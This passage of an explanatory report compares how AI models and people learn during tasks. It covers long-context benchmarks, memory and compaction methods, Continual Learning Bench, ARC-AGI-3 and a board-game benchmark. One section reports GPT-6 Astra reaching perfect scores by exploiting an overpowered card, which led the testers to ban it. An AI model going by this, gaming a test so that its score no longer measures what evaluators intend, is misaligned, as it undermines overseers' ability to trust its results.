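The usual test today is MRCR (multi-round co-reference resolution). The model gets a long artificial conversation in which a user has asked for many pieces of writing, some of them several times. It must then reproduce a particular one, such as the second poem about tapirs, an example from LLM Stats' *OpenAI-MRCR*. In the hardest common version, eight pieces in the conversation match the description, so finding the word "tapir" isn't enough. The score measures how closely the answer matches the original text.

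| Model | Score on the eight-piece version, 512,000 to 1 million tokens |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 32.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 36.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 73.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 74.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76% (at 1 million) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.3% |

The top score comes from *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's autumn 2026 announcement of the model. Between 256,000 and 512,000 tokens, Astra scored 100.0% and the older GPT-5.6 Sol scored 91.5%. When the length doubled, Sol's score fell by almost 18 points and Astra's by less than four. OpenAI reports each model's best result across all settings for how long it reasons, so a customer who chooses a quicker setting may see lower scores.

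Progress before that was uneven. CodingFleet, a website that collected the scores for GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 earlier in 2026, notes that Opus 4.7 did far worse than its predecessor, Opus 4.6. A firm that switched to the newer model could have found it worse at using the senior editor's early remarks.

Comparable figures for the newest Claude and Gemini models are scarce. OpenAI's announcement leaves their scores on this test blank. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (August 2026) gives results for Google's own version of MRCR, averaged over texts of up to 128,000 tokens. Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 97.0%, GPT-5.6 Terra 93.5% and Claude Sonnet 5 81.5%. These texts fill at most about an eighth of a million-token window, and the same models might do much worse with a full one. Small models already struggle at this length. Google DeepMind lists 66.4% for the largest of its open Gemma 4 models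 and 19.1% for the smallest.

Astra's result is relevant to learning during a task, but not to what the model keeps after the conversation ends. A model that can reliably find one of eight near-identical passages in a million tokens should also be able to find what the senior editor said on Monday morning, at least when something in the current report points to it.

### Combining many passages

Some jobs require the model to use many remarks, not just find one. The senior editor might ask which buildings appear under two different names in the week's hundred reports. No single passage contains the answer, so the model has to compare all the reports.

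GraphWalks, a test that OpenAI published in 2025, isolates this skill. It fills the window with a long list of links between points that have meaningless names. In the easier task, the model lists a given point's parents, which are all the points that link directly to it. In the harder task, breadth-first search (BFS), the model starts from one point and follows the links for a set number of steps. The score, F1, falls when the model leaves out correct points or adds wrong ones. If it lists eight of the ten correct points and nothing else, it scores about 89 out of 100.

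The website Agentpedia summarises the scores that Anthropic published in June 2026:

| Task | Length | Claude Mythos 5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow links (BFS) | 256,000 tokens | 91.1 | 85.9 |
| Follow links (BFS) | 1 million tokens | 79.4 | 68.1 |
| List parents | 1 million tokens | 97.5 | 83.3 |

At a million tokens, Mythos 5 found nearly all the separate links that ended at one point, but it scored 18 points lower on breadth-first search (BFS), where it had to follow links from one to the next. Missing one link in BFS can mean missing everything beyond it. The table also shows that Mythos 5's BFS score fell about 12 points between 256,000 tokens and a million. The models in the table are older than GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, which may well do better.

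Anthropic has since moved to a test closer to real work. ProgramBench is the only long-context test in its *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1. The model gets a finished program and its documentation. It can run the program but cannot read its code, and it must write new code that behaves the same way. The tasks range from small utilities to the database system SQLite. On average, Fable 5.1's programs passed 87.6% of the hidden checks, compared with 85.4% for Claude Opus 5. Some attempts filled the million-token window.

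Anthropic considers this a strong measure of long-context ability. It shows that a model can keep a large project going in one context window. This is learning during a task in a practical sense, since the model has to work out how the program behaves by running it. But the score doesn't separate the use of context from programming skill. A model that fails to recall an earlier finding can also rerun the program or reopen a file, as a human programmer would.

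Splitting a job between several context windows avoids some of the computation. Together, five agents that read 200,000 tokens each make a fifth as many comparisons as one agent that reads a million. In Anthropic's experiments with ProgramBench, a team of five copies of the model reached 60% in half the time a single copy needed. But the team used more tokens in total, and each agent had only the information it had read itself or that the others had put in their messages and shared code. A question about which buildings appear under two names is hard to divide, because the two names may be in different agents' windows.

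### Noticing that a remark is out of date

Suppose the client decides on Thursday to state rents in full. Monday's remark about thousands is still in the window, word for word, and both remarks match a query about how to write a rent. If their keys score the same, softmax splits the attention equally between them. The model then has to use their order, or a phrase such as "from now on", to determine that Thursday's remark replaces Monday's.

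MRCR tests part of this, since the model must keep track of which poem came second, but the question specifies which poem to return. When the employee or the model writes a rent on Friday, nobody asks for the later of two conflicting rules, so the writer has to notice the conflict.

In *Unable to Forget* (2025), Wang and Sun gave models a stream of labels whose values kept changing, then asked for the last value of each. Accuracy fell steadily as the number of earlier values grew, even though the right answers came just before the question. The models tended to answer with a value that had since been replaced, and telling them to ignore the earlier values helped only a little. The models they tested are now more than a year old.

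The tests from 2026 measure this skill less directly. In the database test by Asawa and colleagues, a system that still relies on its earlier findings after the tables have changed will send queries that no longer work. This makes the change easier to notice than a new house style, which produces no error message. The overall score also depends on how well the system explores. OpenAI describes a related improvement in GPT-6 Astra but gives no score for it. It says earlier models sometimes treated a new instruction as a whole new goal and dropped constraints that still applied, whereas Astra adds the new requirement to the old ones. An excellent result on MRCR is therefore weak evidence that a model will follow a rule it was given the day before.

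### Holding little and choosing well

A person has almost the opposite strengths. Working memory holds only a few items, and nobody could read a million tokens and then recite the second of eight poems about tapirs. But by Friday the employee has reduced a week of remarks to a few rules, and doesn't need to search the remarks before writing each rent. A change of rule is easy to remember because it contradicts one of the rules the employee already knows.

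This selection also keeps accumulated experience from making work harder. The employee's hundredth report takes less effort than the first, whereas each token of the model's hundredth report requires more computation than any before it, because the conversation has grown. But selection also leads to errors. An employee may forget a detail that turns out to matter, or slip back into writing thousands after the rule has changed. The model still has the exact wording of both remarks and can check it if someone asks. Once the context window is full, though, a model that continues through compaction also has to discard information.

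## Summaries, notes and stored memories when the context fills up

The editing firm's context window fills up after five days. The harness, the software that feeds the model its input and runs its tools, then has to remove something before work can continue. It can shorten the conversation, move parts of it into storage, or spread the work over several windows. The model's weights don't change, so these techniques matter most for keeping what the model has learned, the second of the three claimed human advantages.

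### Compaction

In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the harness counts tokens as a session grows. According to *Codex CLI Context Compaction*, a guide from March 2026, compaction starts by the time the window is 90% full. Users can make it start earlier but not later, because sessions used to overflow and cause errors. Codex keeps the model's summary and all the user's messages, according to *Codex CLI Context Management Research*. The model's replies and the results of its commands are lost unless the summary covers them.

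When the window fills up again, the model writes a new summary and the harness discards the old one. A month of reports would trigger at least four compactions. If each one preserved 90% of what the model had worked out in the first week, about 66% would be left after four. OpenAI acknowledges that a compaction can leave out why a fix failed or how part of a program behaves. Such details are easy to omit because they may not matter until days later.

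### Notes and searchable history

A notes file is stored outside the conversation, so compaction doesn't affect it, and the model can edit it while working. The essay *Prosaic Continual Learning* recommends keeping short notes in the window at all times and writing longer documentation that the model opens when needed. For the property manager, the short notes might include the rule about rents and the location of a file on last month's difficult cases.

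OpenAI's *Memories* describes a similar Codex feature, off by default, that carries a user's preferences, conventions and known pitfalls from earlier conversations into new ones. OpenAI advises teams to keep rules that must always apply in a file that people maintain, rather than relying on memories alone.

Notes lose whatever the model doesn't write down, and they can also fill up. *SCLATE* (Jung, Salekin and colleagues at Apple, 1 October 2026) compared several harnesses. One of them, Hermes, has small built-in notes and rejects new facts once they are full. On a test of facts from earlier sessions, two models scored 66% and 51% with these notes, against 85% and 91% with the notes in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. When the researchers added a memory store without the size limit to Hermes, the scores rose to 77% and 74%.

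In September 2026, OpenAI introduced an experimental Codex mode that combines notes with search. The harness shows the model how much space is left in its context window, according to *Codex CLI v0.153.0* (2026). The model keeps notes as it works and can start a new window itself, as users explain in the forum thread *Experimental Context Management / Compaction in Codex*. It can also search its earlier windows for a requirement or test result missing from its notes. OpenAI released the mode turned off by default and said it would become the default for GPT-6 Astra within weeks.

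This removes the main weakness of compaction, since the original text remains available. But the model will search only if its context suggests that something is missing. When Jung and colleagues let ten models search their earlier sessions during a simulation of 30 workdays, only Gemini 3.7 Flash did so often, in 7.6% of its tool calls. No other model exceeded 1.6%. Gemini also scored higher than every other model when the researchers turned the memory features off.

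### Memory stores, playbooks and sub-agents

Mem0, a memory store, automates the choice of what to keep. Asawa and colleagues explain that it extracts short memories from the conversation at each step. Before the next step, it finds the stored memories most relevant to the current situation and adds them to the context window. They set it to retrieve ten at a time. This limit keeps token use low however large the store becomes, but the model can't use any memory ranked below the top ten at that step.

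ACE (agentic context engineering) maintains a playbook, a collection of lessons that it revises after each task. It can combine several experiences into one general rule, as the employee does by the end of the first week, but the rule may be based on a coincidence.

A model can also give parts of the work to sub-agents, which are copies of itself with their own context windows. A reader's comment on *Prosaic Continual Learning* describes a version called recursive language models. The harness stores a long text in a small programming environment instead of putting it into the main model's window. The main model can print the beginning, search for a keyword, or start copies of itself on separate chunks and collect their answers. According to the comment, this improved GPT-5's results on long texts at a similar median cost, but took several times as long. The main model receives only what each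 copy reports, not everything the copy read.

Some systems also reorganise their memories between sessions. GBrain, an add-on that Jung and colleagues tested, runs a consolidation job every simulated night. The timing resembles replay in the sleeping brain. However, replay changes the connections between nerve cells, while GBrain's job produces text that the model must read again. Of the memory options available under Claude Code, GBrain scored best for four of the ten models, Mem0 for four and a store called Hindsight for two.

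### One price column in three kinds of memory

The database test by Asawa and colleagues shows how a memory can go out of date. At first, the column "prc" holds the current price of each electronics product. After question 20, a migration adds a column "prc_v2" with updated prices but leaves the old one in place. A query to the old column still runs, but returns a plausible number that is now wrong. Asawa and colleagues tell the model that a migration has happened and give it feedback when an answer is wrong, but it has to find out which of its beliefs no longer hold.

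If the window fills up shortly before the migration, a good summary will include the column's name and the fact that prices are in cents. If it leaves out the unit, the model may report prices a hundred times too high until it checks again. If the window fills up after the model has discovered the new column, the next summary may still repeat the old rule. Codex would keep a user's message announcing the migration word for word, but it would keep the information from the query result that revealed the new column only if the summary included it.

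A model that keeps a notes file has to find the line about "prc" and change it. If it only adds a line about "prc_v2", later sessions start with two conflicting rules. In a talk in August, Asawa suggested that a model may be too confident in what it has already written down, which would make the notes harder to revise than a fresh impression.

Retrieval can fail even when the store contains the right fact. The first twenty questions might produce a dozen memories about "prc" and cents, and the migration only one about "prc_v2". All of them are relevant to a question about electronics prices, so the old ones could take all ten places. To prevent this, the memory system has to detect that the new fact replaces the old ones.

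Retrieval did well on this task. With GPT-5.4 as the model throughout, past experience added 12.9 points out of a possible 40 with Mem0, 8.3 with the whole history kept in the window, 6.4 with the model's own notes, and 2.4 with ACE. These totals include the questions before the migration, so they don't show which system best handled the changed price column.

### The six tasks of Continual Learning Bench

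The database task is one of six in Continual Learning Bench. In each task, the items share a hidden structure that a model can't know from training but can work out from experience.

| Field | Items | What a learner can discover |
|---|---|---|
| Software engineering | 19 bugs in two open-source projects | Where the important code is and how to test it |
| Radio monitoring | 90 scans of a frequency band | Which channels exist, including those that are silent at the moment |
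| Epidemiology | 20 reports from five studies of a fictional disease | Which traits affect survival, although each study names and codes them differently |
| Databases | 40 questions | Which tables and columns hold what, and in which units |
| Poker | 120 hands against opponents with fixed habits | How each opponent bets |
| Sales forecasting | 12 yearly forecasts for a furniture retailer | How demand grows for each type of product and city |

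Two or three specialists in each field checked that the task was realistic and that earlier items would help with later ones. In the software and database tasks, a system scores higher if it reaches a correct answer in fewer steps. In poker, its score is its winnings.

Since the tasks use different scales, Asawa and colleagues divide the gain from experience by the room for improvement:

normalised gain = (average with experience − average without) / (maximum − average without)

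On the database task, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 0.551 out of 1 with experience and 0.205 without. This gain of 0.346 is about 44% of the largest possible gain, 0.795. No learner could reach 100%, because it would have to answer even the first question about an unknown database without exploring it.

Asawa and colleagues published these results in June 2026. The gains are averages over the six tasks, and the cost is for one run through all of them.

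| How the system keeps experience | Model | Normalised gain | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history in the window | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% | $30.4 |
| Claude Code, with compaction | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% | $38.6 |
| Mem0 | GPT-5.4 | 20.2% | $18.3 |
| Full history in the window | GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | $18.4 |
| Full history in the window | Claude Opus 4.7 | 19.5% | $49.6 |
| The model's own notes | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2% | $31.5 |
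| Full history in the window | Gemini 3 Flash | 16.4% | $7.6 |
| Codex, with compaction | GPT-5.4 | 14.6% | $27.2 |
| The model's own notes | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 9.4% | $13.3 |
| ACE | GPT-5.4 | 8.6% | $62.8 |
| The model's own notes | GPT-5.4 | 7.8% | $14.3 |
| Full history in the window | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.2% | $15.2 |

Asawa and colleagues conclude that keeping the full history beats dedicated memory systems. This holds for ACE, which cost the most and gained little, but not for Mem0, which matched the full history at the same cost when both used GPT-5.4. The margins of error for these two gains are wide, at about 6 and 9 points. Keeping the full history is possible only while it fits in the context, so for the editing firm's second week, the useful comparison is between the remaining methods.

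The scores aren't final either. On Asawa and colleagues' public leaderboard in late November, the full history and Claude Code tied for first at 24.1%, Mem0 had 22.4% and ACE 7.7%. The score for GPT-5.4's own notes had risen from 7.8% to 15.6%. The leaderboard still listed the same twelve systems and none of the models released since June. The organisers were still working on human scores for some tasks, so nobody yet knows how far 25.4% is from a person's score.

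### Stability and plasticity

The benchmark mostly measures learning during a task, but Asawa and colleagues also tried to separate how well a system reuses old knowledge from how fast it picks up new knowledge. They split the normalised gain into stability and plasticity, which are each weighted by the number of items they cover and add up to the whole gain. Stability is the gain on the first item after conditions change, when the system has only its earlier experience to go on. Plasticity is the gain on the items that follow, after the system has had feedback under the new conditions.

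Sonnet 4.6 with its own notes had the most stability, and the full history and Claude Code had the most plasticity. Both ACE and GPT-5.4 with its full history had almost no stability. The measure is narrow because, in poker, the opponent changes only four times in 120 hands, so only four hands can show what the system carried over. A system that needs one hand to recognise an old opponent gets credit for plasticity even though it is using an old memory.

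Keeping notes sometimes made performance worse. In poker, Sonnet 4.6 won 115 big blinds (the larger of the two compulsory bets) when it kept notes, but 317 when it started fresh on every hand. In sales forecasting, the same model with the same kind of notes gained more than any other system. The model may have wrongly applied notes about one poker opponent's habits to the next opponent, whereas the growth rates in the sales task never changed.

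The sales task shows another failure, in which a model overreacted to its latest score and ignored the earlier one. It decided that it had been predicting too many sales of a bed frame in New York, so it forecast steady sales of about 230 a year. When its overall score then fell slightly, from 0.945 to 0.936, it forecast growth of about 16% a year, from 321 to 580.

In the epidemiology task, a model's notes contained relevant evidence from earlier studies. At the fifteenth report, the model decided that 28 of the 36 patient groups belonged to another study and gave them all the same three survival figures, for which it received almost no credit. Better storage wouldn't have helped, because the model failed to see that the evidence in its notes applied.

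A test can also make all memory systems look alike if its tasks are mostly unrelated. In *AgentCL*, also from June 2026, Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues built sequences in which a later task can reuse a solution, a piece of evidence or a procedure from an earlier one, and compared them with ordinary sequences of coding, research and reasoning tasks, which don't guarantee such reuse. Memory designs hardly differed on the ordinary sequences, but on the constructed ones they differed clearly in how well they learned new things. On ordinary sequences and new tasks, memory often helped little and sometimes made results worse.

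### Later models and longer jobs

Jung and colleagues tested newer models over a period much like the editing firm's month. Their simulation has 346 rounds of work over 30 workdays, and the harness shuts the agent down between sessions. These are the shares of rounds that three models passed in Claude Code:

| Memory | Claude Opus 4.8 | Gemini 3.7 Flash | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, apart from searching old sessions | 48.6% | 63.9% | 40.5% |
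| Built-in notes | 60.4% | 79.2% | 50.3% |
| Built-in notes and Mem0 | 66.8% | 79.2% | 56.4% |
| Built-in notes and GBrain | 67.6% | 79.5% | 53.8% |

In the two harnesses also tested with memory turned off, all ten models scored higher with any form of memory than with none. This is good evidence that notes help a model keep what it has learned. Jung and colleagues correctly stress that an added memory system doesn't reliably beat the built-in notes, but it scored lower in only 11 of 50 comparisons, eight of them in Hermes.

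The results are less encouraging when the job is to find a better solution rather than to remember a rule. In *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch*, published in November 2026, Qin, Deng and colleagues gave five agents sequences of three to five related machine-learning problems, with 30 minutes for each problem. One copy of each agent kept its conversation, files and results from problem to problem, while another started each problem from scratch.

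All five agents found good solutions sooner when they kept their experience. A quarter of the way to the deadline, their best solutions were 24 points ahead, on a 100-point scale, of those from copies that had started from scratch, but by the deadline the lead had shrunk to 1.2 points. Sonnet 4.6 finished 7.6 points ahead on average, while Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol finished slightly behind. Experience helped the agents start faster or better, but it didn't make them better at improving a solution once they had one. Most of these comparisons are based on a single pair of runs.

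Qin and colleagues also tested notes alone. Agents started each problem in a fresh session with a set of "insight cards", on which they had recorded earlier findings, the evidence for them and when they might not apply. Some agents got cards from an unrelated series of problems instead. Relevant cards gave Opus 5, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 Sol a better first solution than unrelated ones did, but made their search over the whole half hour less efficient. For Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, unrelated cards improved the final result about as much as relevant ones, so the benefit can't have come mainly from what the agents had learned about the problem.

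### The argument that notes are enough

*Prosaic Continual Learning* argues that long context windows, good summaries and detailed documentation can replace weight updates for most practical purposes. People need lasting changes in the brain because they can hold little in working memory. A model can hold far more in its context and can read a file about as fast as a person recalls a memory, so it may not need lasting changes to its weights.

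The essay supports this with arithmetic. If a task takes up half of a million-token window, the other half is free for notes. Ten tasks a day, each adding 1,000 tokens of notes, would fill that half in 50 days. By then, or soon after, the developer will have released a better model, which receives the notes and condenses them. The editing firm would need much less space, since even 1,000 tokens of new rules a day would come to 22,000 in a month, about 2% of the window.

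On this view, memory has worked poorly so far because writing good notes is hard. The model has to separate what it learned in this session from what it already knew from its weights, then predict how a fresh copy will understand the note. The essay proposes training models to do this. After each task, the model would write notes and be rewarded for how well a fresh copy does with them on similar and unrelated tasks. The unrelated tasks would teach the model when to ignore a note, and a length penalty would keep the notes short.

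Jung and colleagues tried something close to this with a small Qwen model of four billion weights. They trained it on the first 20 days of their simulation, using feedback from a larger model, and tested it on the last ten. With Mem0 in Claude Code, its score rose from 10.1% to 21.8%. The score also rose from 9.2% to 16.8% without any memory, which means much of the improvement did not come from better notes. Training also changed the notes. In Hermes with the Hindsight store, the share of stored facts that mentioned one of the simulation's working rules rose from 23.6% to 40.6%.

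Better selection of notes helps strong coding agents too. *From Memory to Guide* (October 2026) adds to Codex a component that assembles stored procedures to suit the current stage of the work. The share of checks passed rose from 29.9% to 37.1% on four programming projects that took more than eight hours each on average. The main agent used 32% fewer tokens, not counting those the new component used.

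But more notes also mean more chances to apply the wrong one. *MemDev-Bench* (2026), which tests coding agents on the histories of real projects, found that memory can help but tends to cause more new failures when the history contains more irrelevant material. In *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026), the same stored skill could improve or reduce overall performance, depending only on whether the system retrieved it for the type of problem it came from or for every type. An employee with two property managers as clients could likewise apply one client's rule to the other if the file doesn't say whose rule it is.

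The argument is therefore strongest for knowledge that someone can put into words, such as the property manager's rules, and for clients whose rules rarely change. It is weaker for skill. Even according to the essay, notes give a model information but don't make it more intelligent, and greater intelligence has to wait for the next model. In the experiments by Qin and colleagues, experience saved the strongest agents time but didn't improve their work.

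*Beyond Static Intelligence* (Asawa, 2026), a talk on Continual Learning Bench, describes the full history as only a surprisingly strong starting point, because the benchmark's sequences may be too short to expose the limits of using the full history. The longest has 120 items, while the employee edits 440 reports in a month. Asawa expects another year or two of easy improvements from methods that don't change the weights, but thinks weight updates will matter more in the long run. The benchmark hasn't yet tested any system that updates its weights.

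## People and models learning unfamiliar games

Continual Learning Bench still lacks human scores for some of its tasks, but two other tests from 2026 compare models with people. Both use games that models are unlikely to know from training. In ARC-AGI-3, the player gets a small computer game without instructions and has to work out how to win. In EBR-bench, the player gets a rulebook and plays the same long board game ten times. The models' weights stay frozen in both tests, so a model can keep what it learns about a game only in its context window or notes.

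### Games without instructions

The ARC Prize Foundation launched ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026. The player moves in turns, but nobody explains what the moves do or what counts as winning. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from September, lists four things the player must do. The player must explore, because trying moves is the only way to get information. They must use the results to understand the game well enough to predict what the next move will do. They must also guess the goal, since the game rarely signals success. Finally, they must plan a route to the goal and change the plan when something unexpected happens.

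People learned the video game by Dubey and colleagues quickly because they recognised the keys and ladders. ARC Prize leaves such familiar things out of its games, which require only core knowledge, the kind of basic understanding of objects that infants may start out with.

Before the launch, ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public without selecting them for skill at puzzles. It paid them $115 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for every game they finished, and they attempted about nine games each. People could solve every game. For each level of a game, the human baseline is the median number of actions among the players who completed it. If five people finish a level in 20, 30, 40, 70 and 200 actions and a sixth gives up, the baseline is 40. Because the median excludes people who give up, the baseline is harder to beat than a typical tester's performance, though the best players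 do much better.

Counting actions directly measures sample efficiency, since each action is one piece of experience with the game. This measure does not count thinking, so a model can use thousands of tokens to reason about a single move without lowering its score.

### From under 1% to 99.9%

At the launch, every leading model scored below 1%. The best, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50% (Buntz, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7%*). In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only its own notes, and 99.9% when the harness also kept its reasoning from one request to the next.

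In another run with its reasoning kept, this time at the highest effort setting, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96.0% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. That would be about 48 actions on a level where the median finisher needs 100.

ARC Prize had expected people to stay ahead on this measure even after models could finish the games, because models would need far more exploration. Programs that search by brute force still need that extra exploration, but leading language models tend either to fail to understand a game or to play it about as efficiently as a person once they understand it.

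This is strong evidence against the first claimed human advantage, learning during a task, at least for small games. It is also evidence against the third, learning from little data, if we count only the data Astra saw from the first move onward and not the text it needed beforehand. Some of the games are public, so OpenAI may also have trained Astra on similar ones, although these scores come from a separate set that ARC Prize calls semi-private.

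### Notes alone, or notes and reasoning

In ARC Prize's standard harness, the model takes only its chosen notes from one request to the next. Any reasoning it didn't write down is gone. The second harness, called the provider adapter, uses OpenAI's own features to keep the model's hidden reasoning between requests, and it compacts the conversation when it gets long. ARC Prize ran Astra in both harnesses at six settings for how much it reasons:

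| Reasoning effort | Notes only | Cost | Reasoning kept | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% | $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% | $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

Astra's weights are the same in both harnesses, so the gap in its scores comes from what reaches its context window. Astra did well at every effort setting when its reasoning was kept. When it had only its notes, its score rose from 17.5% at low effort to 62.7% at maximum. Thinking longer on each turn probably let Astra rediscover some of what it had lost, but this can't explain why it did better with no reasoning than with a little.

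The run that kept only notes and lost the reasoning also cost more at every setting. In games that Astra solved at the same effort in both harnesses, it used 49% fewer tokens when its reasoning was kept.

Poor note-taking doesn't seem to be the explanation. ARC Prize found Astra's notes more precise and compact than those of other models. Astra invented an algebra-like shorthand for each game, in which "extend8 to3; retract10 to2" stood for two steps of a plan involving mechanisms 8 and 10. Astra kept track of objects, positions, rules and unfinished plans. But even good notes may leave out which ideas the model has rejected and why it kept the others.

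The editing firm's model is in a similar position at the start of each new conversation, because its notes contain the client's rules but not the reasoning behind them. A person playing a game remembers much of their reasoning from one move to the next, so the adapter gives the fairer comparison for learning during a task. The notes-only result is more relevant to the second claimed advantage, keeping what was learned, and suggests that notes still lose some of it.

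ARC Prize believes that a future general AI should be able to solve the games in the standard harness. It will publish both scores from now on, so readers will need to check which one they are looking at. OpenAI lists Astra's 99.9% next to 30.2% for Claude Opus 5 and 17.8% for its own GPT-5.6 Sol, but its footnote mentions changed harness settings only for Astra. If the other two scores come from the standard harness, they should be compared with Astra's 62.7%.

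### The limits of small games

ARC Prize calls the result a step change but doesn't claim that Astra is a general intelligence. The games are small, the same move in the same situation always has the same effect, and each game has a fixed goal. In office work, by contrast, the property manager may change a rule on Thursday, and nobody can say exactly what a perfect report would look like.

People and models also played under different conditions. The human testers had no scratch pad, whereas a model can write down exact coordinates and read them again on every turn. ARC Prize tried Astra in a third harness, PRO-LONG, where it could run its own code. In a maze-like game, Astra wrote a program to find its way, then added others to handle combat and moving patrols and to check its predictions against what happened. ARC Prize treats these results as the joint performance of the model and its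 tools.

Astra learned efficiently in terms of actions, but running it was expensive. ARC Prize spent $18,817 on the 99.9% run. It paid people about $12.78 per game attempted, before bonuses, so the same money would have covered nearly 1,500 human attempts.

### Ten playthroughs of one board game

ARC-AGI-3 shows whether a player can work out a new game, but not whether the player gets better at a hard game after many hours of practice. Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, tests for such improvement with *Earthborne Rangers*, a card-based board game about exploring a wilderness. According to Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, the game was chosen because it is obscure, so models are unlikely to have memorised it. It also needs little spatial reasoning, a weakness of many models, and combines long-term strategy with turn-by-turn tactics.

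A run consists of ten playthroughs of the game's first five days. An experienced person needs two to four hours for each playthrough. The player can achieve up to 21 objectives, such as completing a mission or unlocking a reward, but has to discover what they are. The run's score is the better of the last two playthroughs. Players know this from the start, so they can use the first eight to experiment. Epoch AI now repeats the run five times for each model.

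The model can look up the rules, the cards and the map at any time. Its context fills up several times during a single playthrough, and the harness compacts it each time. The model can also keep a directory of notes, which Epoch AI encourages it to use for details it may need later.

### Flat curves in July 2026

Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (1 July 2026) reported the first results. At the time, runs lasted 10 or 30 playthroughs, and only the last fifth counted toward the score. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 did not improve over 30 playthroughs and stayed far below an experienced player's 20 objectives. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 scored higher than their predecessors from a year earlier, but only because they started higher.

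Epoch AI guessed that beginners would achieve zero to eight objectives on their first playthrough, mostly towards the lower end, and that many would do worse than the models. If so, the models' problem in July was that practice didn't help them, not that they started badly.

They were especially bad at managing fatigue. In this game, an obstacle or hostile creature that the player fails to deal with removes cards from the player's deck, and the day ends when the deck runs out. The deck starts with 24 cards. Epoch AI's figures fit a simple formula, in which the player uses up one card per round anyway and loses the rest to fatigue:

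rounds per day = 24 / (1 + fatigue per round)

| Player | Fatigue per round | Rounds per day |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0.6 | 15 |
| GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.1 | 7.7 |
| Random moves | 3.5 | 5.3 |

The models therefore had about half as many rounds as the expert. They often pursued an objective while ignoring a threat they could easily have dealt with, and they kept doing so in later playthroughs.

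The models also experimented too little. Players choose their deck before each playthrough, and the best deck may allow twice the score of the worst. Epoch AI sorts decks into 32 types, based on four backgrounds, four specialties and two roles. Most playthroughs were free for practice, so a sensible player would have tried many types, but each model used its favourite type in at least half of its practice playthroughs, and some never tried another. Newer models weren't better at this. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.1 tried four to five times as many decks as Opus 4.8.

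The models achieved only 2 to 3.5 more objectives when Epoch AI gave them an experienced player's tips on strategy and tactics. A later guide with step-by-step instructions helped more. So in July, the models didn't discover good strategies for themselves and struggled to apply general advice.

*Guo ら* (Fukai, 2026), a summary in Japanese, describes research from August 2026 with similar findings. Yingying Guo and colleagues had 32 students play 709 matches of three competitive games, and had four agents designed to improve from experience play the same games. They looked at how players chose their moves rather than how often they won. After about ten matches, the students had mostly stopped taking the biggest immediate gain and started planning ahead. By the measure used for each game, 29 of the 32 improved. The agents' improvements were brief and patchy. The researchers concluded that the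 agents reflected on their play but couldn't turn those reflections into lasting changes in how they played.

### Thirteen people at the same game

Between 15 July and 15 August, Epoch AI had people play *Earthborne Rangers* under conditions close to the models'. The players used a text interface built on the same game engine, had the same information and knew that only their last two playthroughs would count. They could stop early if they announced beforehand which two playthroughs would be their last. Epoch AI paid $30 an hour for up to 60 hours, and added 25% for a score of at least 10 (labelled "better than AI") or 50% for at least 15.

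The researchers recruited 15 people through their personal and professional networks. Two dropped out early, which left 13 in the published results. Some had more experience than others with games in general, or with this one. The best of them achieved all 21 objectives.

Thirteen acquaintances of the researchers are a much weaker baseline than ARC Prize's 500 members of the public. Both baselines leave out people who gave up, who may have been the slower learners.

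The human task was harder in one respect, because people had to remember the game from one session to the next. Even at an expert's pace, ten playthroughs take 20 to 40 hours, so people who played all ten must have spread them over several days or weeks. Their task therefore also involved the second claimed advantage, keeping what they had learned. A model has no such breaks between sessions, although it too loses something at each compaction.

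### The card that Astra exploited

The results changed in September with GPT-6 Astra. According to a 7 October update, summarised on Epoch AI's page listing Benjamin Ou's work, Astra achieved a perfect score in over half of its attempts by exploiting one overpowered card. The card lets a player avoid much of the game's difficulty, including the need to manage fatigue and travel efficiently. Earlier models had used the card without identifying how much it could do, but the best human player had found the same trick.

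Epoch AI considers this a legitimate way to play, but banned the card on 22 September because it wanted to measure learning in general, not whether a model finds "one weird trick". It then replaced the scores of GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5 with results from runs without the card. Astra's published score also comes from a run without it. Tests on several other leading models suggest the ban made little difference to them. Since Astra's release, the best models have scored above the median person on average and occasionally matched the best person.

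A firm would value an employee who found such a shortcut, so the ban removes a valuable skill from the test. But a perfect score doesn't show that a model learned from practice. A model that infers from the rules what the card can do could score 21 in both its first playthrough and its tenth.

### Starting skill and improvement with practice

To separate the two, Epoch AI calculates a learning score. For a model, it compares two different kinds of run:

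model's learning score = best of the last two playthroughs in a long run − best of two playthroughs in a separate short run

In the short run, the model has no practice and is told that it must score as high as possible immediately. Asawa and colleagues use a similar method, in which each system also works without its accumulated experience.

Comparing the beginning and end of the long run could be misleading, because a model that knows the early playthroughs don't count may not try to score in them. In July, Gemini 3.1 Pro rushed through playthroughs 21 to 24 of 30 to reach the ones that counted. If a model rushed through its first two playthroughs the same way, it would seem to have learned a great deal by the end.

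People can't do the short run as well as the long one, since nobody can make them forget the game in between. Epoch AI therefore has to use the simpler comparison for them:

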